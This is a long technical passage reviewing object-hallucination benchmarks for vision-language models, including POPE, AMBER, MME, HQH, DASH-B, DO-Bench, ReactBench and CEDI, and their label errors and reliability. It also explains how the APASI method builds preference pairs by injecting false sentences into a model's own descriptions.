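Most of the wrong yes answers involve an object similar or related to the one in the question. COCO's annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and parsley on a plate as broccoli. The wrong no answers involve objects that are easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions that the annotators applied inconsistently, such as whether a teddy bear is a "bear".

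The errors are so lopsided because yes and no questions are built differently. Each yes question is based on a label an annotator applied, so a wrong label produces a wrong answer. A no question has the wrong answer only if the annotators overlooked an object and POPE's procedure then picked it. Most of the 80 classes are absent from any one photograph, so a random pick seldom selects an overlooked object. Error rates are higher on the popular and adversarial splits because common objects, and objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture, are more likely to be there.

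For RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and scored the 17 models again. The order changed considerably:

| Model | Yes-ratio on POPE | Mean F1 on POPE (rank) | Mean F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
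| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

Calling the scooter a motorcycle was correct under the old labels but is an error under the corrected ones. The correction favors models that say yes less often. On the random split, InternVL2.5-26B's false positives rose from 60 to 111, although its answers were the same. Yes is the correct answer to only about 43% of RePOPE's questions, so InternVL2.5-78B, which had seemed too reluctant to say yes, was close to the right ratio. LLaVA-1.5's gain from a constant push towards yes may also have come partly from agreeing with COCO's mistaken labels.

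RePOPE relies on the judgement of two people, and other labellers might label ambiguous cases differently. But the ranking on POPE was already fragile, since only 4.4 points separated the first model from the last. The correction also doesn't make the questions harder. Many models already answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding harder tests such as DASH-B. Chen and colleagues have adopted the new labels for their COCO questions, so their results on those questions can't be compared with older POPE scores.

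### Asking about every class

Across its three splits, POPE covers at most 12 of the 80 COCO classes for each photograph. Kaul and colleagues built a complete version, POPE-C, with a question about every class for each of the 5,000 photographs used in THRONE. This makes 400,000 questions per model. They tested 11 models, and precision fell for all of them:

| Model | Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
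|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | POPE | 81.9% | 90.8% | 86.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | POPE-C | 58.7% | 85.7% | 69.7% |
| LLaVA-1.3 | POPE | 58.0% | 98.4% | 73.0% |
| LLaVA-1.3 | POPE-C | 7.7% | 99.2% | 14.3% |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination, which is true of the number of false objects but not of the error rate per question. The average photograph contains about 3.5 classes, so the answer to about 76 of POPE-C's 80 questions is no. If the precision and recall in the table are totals over all questions, LLaVA-1.5 gave about three correct and two false yes answers per photograph, an error rate of about 3% on absent objects. In POPE, where the answer to half the questions is no, its precision and recall imply that it wrongly answered yes for about 20% of absent objects. POPE-C's absent objects are therefore easier on average, but it asks about so many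 of them that it finds more errors per photograph.

With such a low error rate, label errors matter more. Neuhaus and Hein found that 1.6% of the "no" labels on POPE's random split were wrong or ambiguous, and some of the false "yes" answers in POPE-C probably concern similar cases. But label errors cannot explain LLaVA-1.3's result. Its figures imply about 42 false "yes" answers per photograph, or more than half of all absent objects. This model's F1 on POPE was 73.0%, compared with the 66.7% a model would score by always answering "yes".

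Even answers to the complete set of questions poorly predict what a model will write in a description. Kaul and colleagues compared the order of the 11 models on yes-or-no questions with their order on THRONE. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.2 for POPE and 0.4 for POPE-C. Eleven models are too few for a precise estimate, but the two benchmarks clearly diverge for LLaVA, whose F1 on POPE rose by 13 points from version 1.3 to version 1.5 while its main THRONE score fell from 76.5% to 66.8%.

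Li and colleagues had found much closer agreement within a single model. InstructBLIP answered yes for all 664 objects in its captions, and none of the 1,303 objects for which it answered no appeared there. Elsewhere in their paper, though, its captions averaged about eight words, which leaves room only for the most obvious objects. Longer descriptions give a model more opportunity to contradict its own answers.

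### AMBER's questions

AMBER has a description task and a discriminative part, which consists of 14,216 yes-or-no questions. The existence questions ask about absent objects that annotators expected a model to hallucinate. The attribute questions concern an object's state, number or action, such as whether a dog is running when it is lying down. The relation questions ask whether two objects are in direct contact.

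AMBER computes F1 with "no" as the positive answer, so its F1 is not the same measure as POPE's. Precision is the share of the model's "no" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions with the correct answer "no" that the model gets right. The correct answer to every existence question in AMBER is "no", so on these questions precision is automatically 100%, recall equals accuracy, and a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

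The proportions of no answers for the other questions can be worked out from the published precision, recall and accuracy. They make it possible to compare LLaVA-1.5-7B with a model that always says no:

| Questions | Number | Correct answer is no | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | LLaVA-1.5 F1 | F1 for always saying no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 4,924 | 100% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Attribute | 7,628 | about 50% | 72.0% | 64.6% | about 67% |
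| Relation | 1,664 | about 41% | 73.9% | 65.6% | about 59% |
| All | 14,216 | about 66% | 72.0% | 74.7% | about 80% |

LLaVA-1.5 would thus raise its overall F1 by about five points if it always said no. Wang and colleagues foresaw this problem and report accuracy over all questions as a safeguard. This helps, but a model that always said no would still reach an accuracy of about 66%, only six points below LLaVA-1.5. The AMBER Score, which averages F1 with the share of correct objects in descriptions, has the same weakness. LLaVA-1.5's score would rise from 83.5 to about 86 if it always said no and its descriptions stayed the same.

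Such a shift could help LLaVA-1.5 considerably because the model tends to answer "yes". Wang and colleagues report a yes-ratio of 71.0% for it, compared with 39.7% for GPT-4V. These ratios match the results for the attribute questions alone, about half of which have the answer "yes". Training that only made LLaVA-1.5 answer "no" more often would improve its existence score on AMBER but lower its recall on POPE. A gain on AMBER's existence questions is therefore more convincing if recall on POPE holds steady.

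### MME's paired questions

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) deals with constant answers by asking two questions about each image, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. It has 14 subtasks, but papers on hallucination often report only four: existence, count, position and colour. Each of the four has 30 COCO photographs and 60 questions, which Fu and colleagues wrote by hand instead of generating them from COCO's labels.

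The score for a subtask is the sum of accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, and accuracy+, the percentage of images for which both answers are correct. The maximum is therefore 200. Random guessing would give 50 + 25 = 75 points on average. A model that always answers yes gets one answer right for every image but never both, so it scores 50. mPLUG-Owl, another early model, scored exactly 50 on both count and position.

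Only the existence questions test for object hallucination, and there are too few of them to separate good models. One wrong answer out of 60 lowers accuracy by 1.7 points and accuracy+ by 3.3 points, or 5 points in total. In Fu and colleagues' results from 2023, five models scored 195 on existence, with one mistake each, and five more, including GPT-4V, scored 190, with two mistakes each.

The other subtasks leave more room for improvement. On position, GPT-4V scored only 95, and Muffin, despite scoring 195 on existence, scored 67, which is below the level of guessing. When a paper adds up the four subtask scores, a higher total can come mostly from better answers about number, position or colour, even if the model hallucinates as many objects as before.

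## How far can these benchmark scores be trusted?

CHAIR records false matches and POPE's answer key contains errors, but these flaws don't show how much a score would change if someone repeated the test, reworded it or had people check the results. Yan and colleagues tried to measure this in *Measuring the Measurers*, first released in 2024 and later revised.

One study examined POPE, AMBER, OpenCHAIR, MMHal-Bench and GAVIE, another test in which a language model grades free-form answers. It ran each benchmark on 20 versions of nine open models, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. The models all came out in 2023, so the results may not hold for newer models that follow instructions better.

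### Four checks from psychological testing

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results. To measure test-retest reliability, Yan and colleagues ran each benchmark twice with different random seeds and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of model scores, which is 1 if the sets rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated. To measure parallel-forms reliability, they compared the original benchmark with a reworded version. They replaced description prompts and open questions with synonymous ones, and negated the yes-or-no questions, along the lines of "Is there no chair in the image?", which flipped their correct answers.

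A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Content validity is the share of test items that people judged to have a clear question and a correct answer. Criterion validity is the correlation between the automatic scores and human judgements of the same responses. Yan and colleagues measured both on a random sample of each benchmark.

| Test | Repeated | Reworded | Agreement with people |
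|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.9996 | 0.3563 | 0.9634 |
| AMBER, questions | 0.9986 | 0.3636 | 0.9321 |
| AMBER, descriptions | 0.9378 | 0.5333 | 0.8774 |
| OpenCHAIR | 0.9896 | 0.5510 | 0.6818 |
| MMHal-Bench | 0.8829 | 0.8833 | 0.7518 |
| GAVIE | 0.9091 | 0.9136 | 0.7938 |
| HQH (their own test) | 0.9977 | 0.9856 | 0.9556 |

POPE had a content validity of 0.84, and AMBER's questions had 0.90. Neuhaus and Hein separately checked POPE's photographs and confirmed about 85% of its answers, which is nearly the same as POPE's content validity figure.

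The last column shows only how well each benchmark agrees with people who judged the same responses. POPE's 0.96 therefore means that its program identifies yes and no answers correctly most of the time. It isn't evidence that a model with a good POPE score invents fewer objects elsewhere. Errors that affect all models equally also don't lower a correlation, so a test that reported twice every model's actual hallucination rate could still have a correlation of 1.

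### Why the scores move

Yan and colleagues attribute the low correlations for reworded yes-or-no questions to models that favour one answer. Otter answered yes to 76% of POPE's questions and to 80% of the negative versions, although every correct answer had flipped. Its accuracy fell from 66% to 46%. Qwen-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to exactly 50% because it answered no to 98% of the negative questions.

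Answer bias is probably not the whole explanation. Qwen-VL could tell many present objects from absent ones when the question had its usual form, so its collapse may come more from trouble with negation than from trouble with images. A bare "no" in reply to "Is there no chair?" is ambiguous even between people. The figure of 0.3563 therefore seems too pessimistic for someone who uses POPE's normal wording, but it is another reason to report the yes-ratio.

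When models write descriptions, their scores vary with the prompt mainly because it affects how much they write. With OpenCHAIR's reworded prompt, a version of InstructBLIP built on FLAN-T5 wrote a tenth as much and rose from outside the top five to second place.

Tests that use a language model as judge are less sensitive to rewording, but their scores vary more when the test is repeated. In this study, GPT-4o was the judge, and three of the top five models changed between two runs of GAVIE with the same prompts. The leading scores were only a few tenths of a point apart on GAVIE's scale, so small inconsistencies in grading were enough to reorder them.

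A judge can also give high grades to flawed text. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) had GPT-4o grade descriptions of 50 COCO photographs from 1 to 10 for hallucination and detail. PAI, one of the methods tested, often produced repetitive text, and the repetition inflated both grades. The paper added a third grade for fluency to expose the problem. GPT-4o received the photographs, so access to the image doesn't prevent this kind of error.

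### The replacement, HQH

Yan and colleagues designed HQH (High-Quality Hallucination benchmark) to avoid these problems. It has 4,000 open-ended questions about photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed annotations of objects, attributes and relations. The questions cover eight topics, including existence, count, colour and text in the image, with 500 questions each. A language model drafted the questions from the annotations, and people removed those with unclear wording or wrong answers.

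A language model scores each response through two simpler tasks instead of giving it a grade. It first decides whether the main answer matches the reference answer. It then counts any further claims that contradict the image, working from text alone. A response is classed as hallucinated if its main answer is wrong or it contains at least one such claim.

LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 57.4% of its responses, and GPT-4o, the best model tested, did so in 37.0%. Checking claims beyond the main answer matters for models that give long explanations. GLM-4V-9B gave a wrong main answer to 32.1% of questions, slightly fewer than GPT-4o's 33.0%, but it made about twice as many false additional claims, and its overall hallucination rate was 42.2%.

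These rates are high partly because HQH counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including errors such as misreading a street sign or counting six birds instead of seven, where the model has not invented an object. HQH's good results in the table also come from the team that built it to pass these four checks. The results are encouraging, but an independent group would need to repeat the checks on newer models.

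### Agreement on individual images

A benchmark can rank models well and still be poor at finding which responses contain errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, looked at this second problem. They asked people to mark false statements about 50 images for each of four models, and compared the number of errors per image with the automatic scores:

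| Model | CHAIR-i | Number of false objects found by CHAIR | MMHal-Bench grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA | −0.29 | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.32 | −0.24 | 0.33 |

For three of the four models, CHAIR-i was slightly lower on the images where people found more errors. One reason is that CHAIR-i measures the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image, while people counted errors. A long response can contain more errors than a short one and still have a lower CHAIR-i. Using CHAIR's raw count of false objects raises the correlation with the human counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B but leaves it near or below zero for the other models. People also marked wrong attributes, relations and text, which CHAIR doesn't cover.

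With 50 images, each correlation has a margin of error of almost 0.3, so the negative values may be due to chance. Li, Wang and colleagues' own measure reached only 0.22 to 0.33. None of these tools can reliably show which individual responses are worse. These results are compatible with the 0.88 that Yan and colleagues found for AMBER, because differences between models are much larger than differences between one model's responses, and averaging over many images removes much of the noise.

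### Do better answers go with better descriptions?

Kaul and colleagues' THRONE paper reports a weak positive rank correlation of 0.2 with POPE, but it covers so few models that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.7. This result does not establish the abstract's claim that errors in descriptions and errors in answers to direct questions are "often anti-correlated". If they were, training that improved a model's POPE score would tend to make its descriptions worse.

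Kaul and colleagues also compared three models with their successors. The later models generally did better on POPE. Their main THRONE scores, in which higher is better, were as follows:

| Earlier and later model | COCO photographs | Objects365 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter v2 and v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-1.3 and LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

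On COCO, all three successors scored lower than their predecessors, but two of the drops are smaller than one point. Only LLaVA shows a clear decline, and it improved on Objects365. Kaul and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between model rankings on the two collections after excluding one outlier. The outlier is evidently LLaVA-1.5, which ranks ninth of 11 on COCO and second on Objects365. With all 11 models included, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.7.

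The evidence that one kind of error rises as the other falls comes largely from one model and one collection of photographs. The weaker claim, that a POPE score is a poor guide to a model's descriptions, is better supported. Of the 11 models tested on COCO, LLaVA-Mistral scored highest, at 77.5, but its precision averaged over classes was only 84.4%. Otter scored lowest, at 22.9, with a precision of 25.2%.

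Kaul and colleagues also showed that one change in training can improve the two kinds of response by very different amounts. They added a task to LLaVA-1.5's training in which the model lists objects, gives their rough positions and marks certain plausible objects as absent. When the labels came from COCO and Visual Genome, the THRONE score rose from 66.8 to 84.1, while F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1% to 86.7%. F1 changed little because precision rose from 81.9% to 89.8% while recall fell from 90.8% to 83.7%. The model also made such a list before responding in the tests. Part of the gain on THRONE may come from training on the same classes that the test counts.

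### POPE near its ceiling

Even a reliable test is of little use if most models get nearly the same score. Recent models have similar scores on POPE. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (September 2026) tested models that fill in many words of a response at once instead of writing from left to right. Despite this very different design, the best of them reached 88.0% accuracy on the random split, 88.4% on the popular split and 84.2% on the adversarial split. InternVL2.5, a left-to-right model from 2024, scored higher on all three.

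Because some of POPE's labels are faulty, even a model that recognised every object could not score much higher than these results. Neuhaus and Hein's check implies that about 5.5% of the benchmark's answers are wrong and 9% are ambiguous. A person who recognised every object perfectly would therefore score between about 85% and 95%, or around 90% if half of the ambiguous labels matched their judgement. A model that scores well above 90% is probably reproducing some of COCO's mistakes.

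Even so, POPE is still widely used. *From Pixels to Prompts* (May 2026), an overview of vision-language models, notes that no single measure of faithfulness to the image has become standard and that researchers usually report CHAIR and POPE along with more specialised tests. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (November 2026) still evaluates its method on CHAIR, AMBER and Object HalBench, using LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Shikra and two somewhat newer models. On Object HalBench, the method reduced the share of responses with a false object by 19.4% for LLaVA-1.5, 49.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.8% for Shikra. Because results vary this much between models, a gain on LLaVA-1.5 alone is a poor basis for predicting how well a method will work on another model.

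### DASH-B

Neuhaus and Hein recommend DASH-B as a harder test. It comes from *DASH* (2025), a project they also worked on. DASH automatically searches for photographs that make a model report an object that isn't there. In one version, the program generates an image that causes this error, then looks for similar real photographs. The search produces groups of related photographs that lead the model to report the same absent object.

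The benchmark has 2,682 photographs and covers 70 kinds of object. For each photograph, it asks the model whether it can see a particular object, with an instruction to answer only yes or no. Half of the photographs contain the object. The project chose the other half, which don't, because models had wrongly answered yes to them. GPT-4o-mini led the project's own ranking.

On DASH, a model that always said yes would be right half the time. Wizwand's *Discriminative Hallucination Detection on DASH* (2026), a page that collects scores from other papers, lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 74.6% in March 2026, InternVL3.5-8B at 68.3%, and the larger InternVL3.5-14B at only 55.8%. If these second-hand figures are right, DASH separates recent models far better than POPE does.

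DASH-B uses photographs that have already fooled a model. Such photographs are unusual, so an error rate on DASH-B doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates on ordinary pictures. Models that resemble the ones used in the search for these photographs may also score worse than equally good models of a different design.

### DO-Bench

In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate wrong answers caused by failing to recognise an object from those caused by being swayed by text. They used an image model to generate 124 scenes, each with an object unusual for the setting, and then edited out a second object that would be typical of it. The correct answer is yes for questions about the unusual object and no for questions about the removed one. Five annotators checked all the images.

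The test has ten questions per scene, 1,240 in total. Four are about the unusual object in the full image. The first is neutral, and the other three begin with a false claim that the object is not there, stated with increasing confidence ("I suspect", "I believe", "I am certain"). Four more follow the same pattern for the missing object, but their wording encourages a false "yes". The last two are neutral questions about the unusual object, one using a crop of its immediate surroundings and the other a crop of the object alone.

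Wang, Chen and colleagues calculate two scores. PerceptionAbility is the average share of correct answers on the two crops. PriorRobust measures how well the model resists the false claims:

$$\text{PriorRobust} = 100\left(1-\frac{A+B}{2}\right), \qquad A=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{m_0}{2}+m_1+m_2+\frac{m_3}{2}\right)$$

Here *m*₀ is the share of unusual objects that the model misses when asked the neutral question, and *m*₁ to *m*₃ are the shares it misses when given the three claims. *B* is the same calculation for false yes answers about the missing objects. A model that always said yes would have *A* = 0 and *B* = 1, so it would score 50. A model that answered every neutral question correctly but agreed with every false claim would score about 17.

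| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6% | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7% | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 47.6% | 89.1 | 36.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8% | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview, with reasoning) | 88.5% | 92.7 | 91.5 |

DO-Bench clearly separates old models from newer ones, and most of the difference is in PriorRobust. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored lower than a model that always says yes would, so it must often have changed its answer to suit the claim. PerceptionAbility is much less informative because the object is present in every crop, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. InstructBLIP-7B got 89.1 despite having the lowest accuracy of all the models.

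The false claims test whether a model will contradict a user who says something untrue about the image. A model could learn to do this without becoming any less likely to add a nonexistent dining table to its own description of a living room, an error that comes from language habits. Neutral questions are more relevant to this ordinary kind of object hallucination, but only four of the ten questions are neutral.

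The differences between the three commercial models' scores are too small to rank them. Their published accuracies are also one to two points lower than their precision and recall imply. Developers have since released newer versions of all three.

### ReactBench

*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026), released in May, is a much larger test, with 4,678 images and 50,012 questions. One of its four tasks deals directly with invented objects. For this task, Zhou and colleagues searched Visual Genome for pairs of things that often occur together, such as a skateboard and its wheels. An image editor then erased one of the two, and people checked the result. The other tasks cover altered attributes, differences between two images, and counting.

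The questions about erased objects take four forms. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 57.8% when the question asked directly whether the skateboard has wheels, and 55.6% when it took the wheels for granted and asked what they are made of. Accuracy was only 31.6% when the question offered an absurd choice, such as whether wheels or chicken wings are under the skateboard, and the correct answer was neither. It was highest, at 69.3%, when the question first reminded the model that skateboards normally have wheels. Zhou and colleagues had expected this reminder to mislead models, and suggest that it may have made them more cautious.

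All the tested models are open. With a standard prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct answered 64.5% of the questions about erased objects correctly, and LLaVA-1.6-7B answered 29.3%. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model, scored 48.0%, slightly below the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B at 50.1%. The overall score combines all four tasks and gives half the weight to short written answers. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking had the highest overall score, 65.3 out of 100, so models still have plenty of room to improve on this benchmark, unlike on POPE.

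Zhou and colleagues also compare question formats. On erased objects, models correctly answered 61.5% of yes-or-no questions, 50.4% of multiple-choice questions and 22.1% of questions that needed a short written answer. The researchers conclude that models lack the visual grounding for free-form responses, but much of the gap between formats may come from lucky guesses. Guessing would give about 50% on yes-or-no questions if both answers were equally common, and 25% with four choices. After a correction for guessing, 61.5% corresponds to knowing about 23% of the answers, close to the 22.1% for written answers.

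Tests with several images at once are harder still. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 36.1% for 29 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 64.4% and GPT-5 63.1%, while the best open models reached about 49%.

### Errors in conversation

People seldom stop after asking a model to describe an image, so Li, Wang and colleagues built CEDI, a test in which GPT-4o simulates a user with a goal, such as a visually impaired person looking for the restroom in a restaurant. GPT-4o generates the user's questions from a list of the objects in the image, their attributes and their relations. Besides ordinary questions and follow-ups, these include questions about plausible objects that are absent and questions with a false premise, such as what the man is using to eat the cake when there is no man.

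Human checkers found more errors in the conversations than in short descriptions. The share of sentences with a hallucination rose from 15.0% to 26.6% for InternVL3-8B and from 18.3% to 38.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some of the increase comes from the trick questions, and some comes from the conversation itself, where an invented object can lead the model to invent more. When the model could see its earlier responses, about 30% of the objects it mentioned in later turns were invented, compared with 21 to 25% when it could not.

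CEDI also includes a newer commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini, with results that show how much the choice of measure matters. The main score counts the changes needed to turn the model's statements into the reference list, so lower is better:

| Model | Changes needed, COCO photographs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.6 | 37.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.1 | 29.1% |
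| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 130.8 | 35.5% |

This score isn't divided by response length, so longer responses have more chances to be penalized, including for true details that the reference list leaves out. LLaVA-1.5 does better than Qwen2.5-VL on this measure, and GPT-4o does better than GPT-5.4 mini, but these rankings are weak evidence that the newer models hallucinate more.

In the comparison most relevant to training, Li, Wang and colleagues tested four methods for reducing hallucination against the unmodified models on 200 images. Only RLAIF-V, which trains on preference pairs, consistently reduced errors in conversation. The others did about as well as the original models or worse. OPERA also showed no improvement in a small check of short descriptions, in which people found errors in 44.7% of sentences from LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA, compared with 18.3% from the ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B.

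## How does a model inject errors into its own descriptions?

What a model can learn from preference pairs depends largely on how the worse response in each pair is made. In APASI, a method from Lu and colleagues, the model makes the worse response by replacing part of its own description with false sentences.

The errors need to be realistic, because a model gains little from learning to reject mistakes it would never make. Lu and colleagues therefore imitate three patterns in real hallucinations: models tend to invent objects that usually accompany the ones in the image, they rely too much on language, and their errors come late in the description.

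### Finding objects that go together

The model first describes about 23,000 photographs in response to prompts such as "Describe the following image." A program then picks out the objects named in each description. It uses WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and lists of synonyms from LVIS, a set of photographs labelled for more than 1,000 kinds of object. This vocabulary is much larger than COCO's 80 classes.

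The program counts how often each pair of objects appears in the same description and stores the counts in a graph, where each object is a node and the line between two nodes is labeled with their count. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, "couch" has high counts with "chair", "dining table" and "book", the objects the model wrongly described as being in the photograph of the black cat.

The graph is built from the model's own descriptions, so it records which objects tend to appear together in them, whether or not those objects were in the photographs. If the descriptions often include nonexistent dining tables near couches, those errors strengthen the link between the two objects. This is useful because the aim is to reproduce the model's tendencies.

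The evidence for this pattern is fairly good. Lu and colleagues report that about 26% of false objects were the object that most often appears with the correct one, which adds to the earlier finding that 68% were among the top five.

### Choosing the sentence to replace

The program multiplies the injection rate by the number of sentences in a description and rounds the result to decide how many sentences to replace. At the usual rate of 0.2, it replaces one sentence in a description of five. Because of the rounding, it also replaces one sentence in a description of three (33%) or seven (14%). For a description of two sentences, the result rounds to zero, and the program discards the description. LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions average 5.5 sentences, and 23,196 pairs remain after the discards.

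The program never replaces the first sentence, because the model would then have too little text to continue from. Among the others it chooses at random, with a higher weight for later sentences. For sentence *k* of *L*, the weight is:

$$w_k = 1 + \frac{k-1}{L}$$

With five sentences, the four eligible ones have weights of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, which add up to 6. The chance that the program picks a given sentence is its weight divided by 6.

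Lu and colleagues checked the pattern behind these weights by deleting one sentence at a time from LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions and recalculating CHAIR-s. With nothing deleted it was 51.0%. The table sets their results beside the chances for a description of five sentences:

| Sentence | Weight | Chance of replacement | CHAIR-s without this sentence | Fall in CHAIR-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | excluded | 0% | 49.8% | 1.2 points |
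| 2 | 1.2 | 20% | 49.6% | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 1.4 | 23% | 47.0% | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 1.6 | 27% | 39.4% | 11.6 points |
| 5 | 1.8 | 30% | 37.0% | 14.0 points |

Errors clearly come late in a description. Deleting the fifth sentence lowers CHAIR-s ten times as much as deleting the second, but the program picks the fifth only 1.5 times as often, so its weights reflect the pattern only weakly. Lu and colleagues describe the last sentence as twice as likely to be sampled as the first, but their formula gives a ratio of 1.8 for five sentences, and in practice the program skips the first sentence.

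### Writing the false sentence without the image

The program then searches the graph for an object that is missing from the description but often appears with the objects in the sentences that will stay. It puts this object into one of 21 templates, chosen at random, such as "There is a ...", "In the background, a ... can be seen" or "On the left, a ... is present".

The model then continues the sentence. It receives the original prompt, the text before the gap and the filled template, but no image, so everything it adds must come from language patterns it has learned. The program puts the finished sentence into the gap and leaves the rest of the description unchanged. If the program replaces several sentences, the model writes the later ones with the earlier false ones already in the text.

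One of Lu and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a man holding a kite in a courtyard. The original description said he seemed to be enjoying his time outdoors and might be about to fly the kite. The program chose "table", and the model produced "There is a table nearby, possibly for holding the kite or other items", which is false but fits the text around it.

Simpler methods worked less well on the same photograph. Without a template, the model wrote that the kite was flying high in the sky. Lu and colleagues judged this to be correct, so the response meant to be worse contained no error. When the program only swapped single words, the resulting description said the man was holding a car, which is absurd enough that it would be easy to reject without looking at the image.

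To support the claim that hallucinations come from language habits, Lu and colleagues measured how much removing the image changes the model's next-token probabilities. On 1,000 COCO photographs, the change was larger after APASI training than before, and the trained model also hallucinated less. But comparing the model before and after APASI training doesn't show that false words in particular come from language habits. Ren and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers, described earlier, is more direct evidence.

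### What each pair can teach

The two responses are identical up to the replaced sentence. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, each given the sentences before it, so the identical part cancels out. If *s* stands for the original sentences and *f* for the false one in position *k*, then, leaving out the image and the prompt:

$$\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p(y^-)} = \log\frac{p(s_k\mid s_{<k})}{p(f\mid s_{<k})} + \sum_{j>k}\log\frac{p(s_j\mid s_{<k},s_k,\ldots)}{p(s_j\mid s_{<k},f,\ldots)}$$

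The first term compares the original sentence with the false one. The sum covers the later sentences, which are the same in both responses but follow different text. If the program replaces the last sentence, the sum has no terms and DPO compares only the original sentence with the false one.

The better response is the model's own unedited description, so it may also contain errors, as such descriptions often do. Lu and colleagues argue that the pair is still valid because the worse response has additional errors, and DPO needs only a difference in quality. For example, if the model invents a chair in the second sentence and the program replaces the fourth, the chair appears in both responses, so training neither rewards nor discourages it. Using the dataset's reference descriptions as the better responses hardly changed the scores.

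The argument fails when the program removes a sentence that already contains one of the model's own errors. Suppose the original description mentions a dining table behind the couch that does not exist, and the program replaces that sentence with one about a lamp that does not exist either. DPO then teaches the model to prefer the sentence about the table, even though both are false.

The deletion test gives a rough idea of how often this happens. If every description had five sentences, the replaced sentence would contain all of the description's false objects in about 0.20 × 1.4 + 0.23 × 4.0 + 0.27 × 11.6 + 0.30 × 14.0 = 8.5% of pairs. The real share is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out descriptions with errors in more than one sentence.

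The injected sentence can also be true, because the program checks that the object is missing from the description but has no way to check the photograph. Lu and colleagues nevertheless write that the templates guarantee a hallucination. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions mention only about half of the objects in the image, and the program picks objects that are likely to be in such a scene. Some of the "false" sentences must therefore name objects that are in the image, and in those pairs the model learns to avoid a correct statement.

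Training on these pairs may also teach the model to prefer vague remarks to statements about objects. In the kite example, the program removed a sentence that was mostly about the man's mood and inserted one about an object. Many other pairs may follow this pattern, because LLaVA-1.5-7B often ends a description with a remark about the atmosphere, and the program is most likely to remove the last sentence. Such a preference would lower CHAIR without making the model attend more closely to the image. The model could also learn to avoid the templates' openings, because every injected sentence starts with one of 21 phrases.

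### Three rounds and two datasets

After training, a model writes different descriptions and makes different mistakes, so the old pairs no longer represent it well. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested a version with three rounds of training. In each round, the latest model describes the photographs again, the program builds a new graph from these descriptions, the model injects new errors, and DPO trains it on the new pairs.

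The injection rate in round *t* is 0.8 − 0.2*t*, so it falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2 over three rounds. In a five-sentence description, the model replaces three sentences with false ones in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. This is an example of curriculum learning, in which training moves from easy examples to hard ones. The later examples are harder because a response with fewer false sentences is more difficult to tell from the original.

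To check that the task becomes harder, Lu and colleagues calculated the model's log-probabilities for both responses in 1,000 pairs. At lower injection rates, the worse responses were more probable and overlapped more with the better ones. Some of this effect is automatic, since a lower rate leaves more of the model's own sentences in the worse response.

The smaller dataset, SI-23k, uses photographs and prompts from LLaVA's instruction data. LLaVA-1.5 had already seen them in its earlier training, but Lu and colleagues discarded the reference descriptions that came with them. The larger dataset, SI-130k, adds photographs from Visual Genome. These need no labels either, so the program simply gives each one a random prompt from SI-23k. The two datasets and the curriculum produce three versions of the trained model:

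| Version | Dataset | Rounds | Injection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
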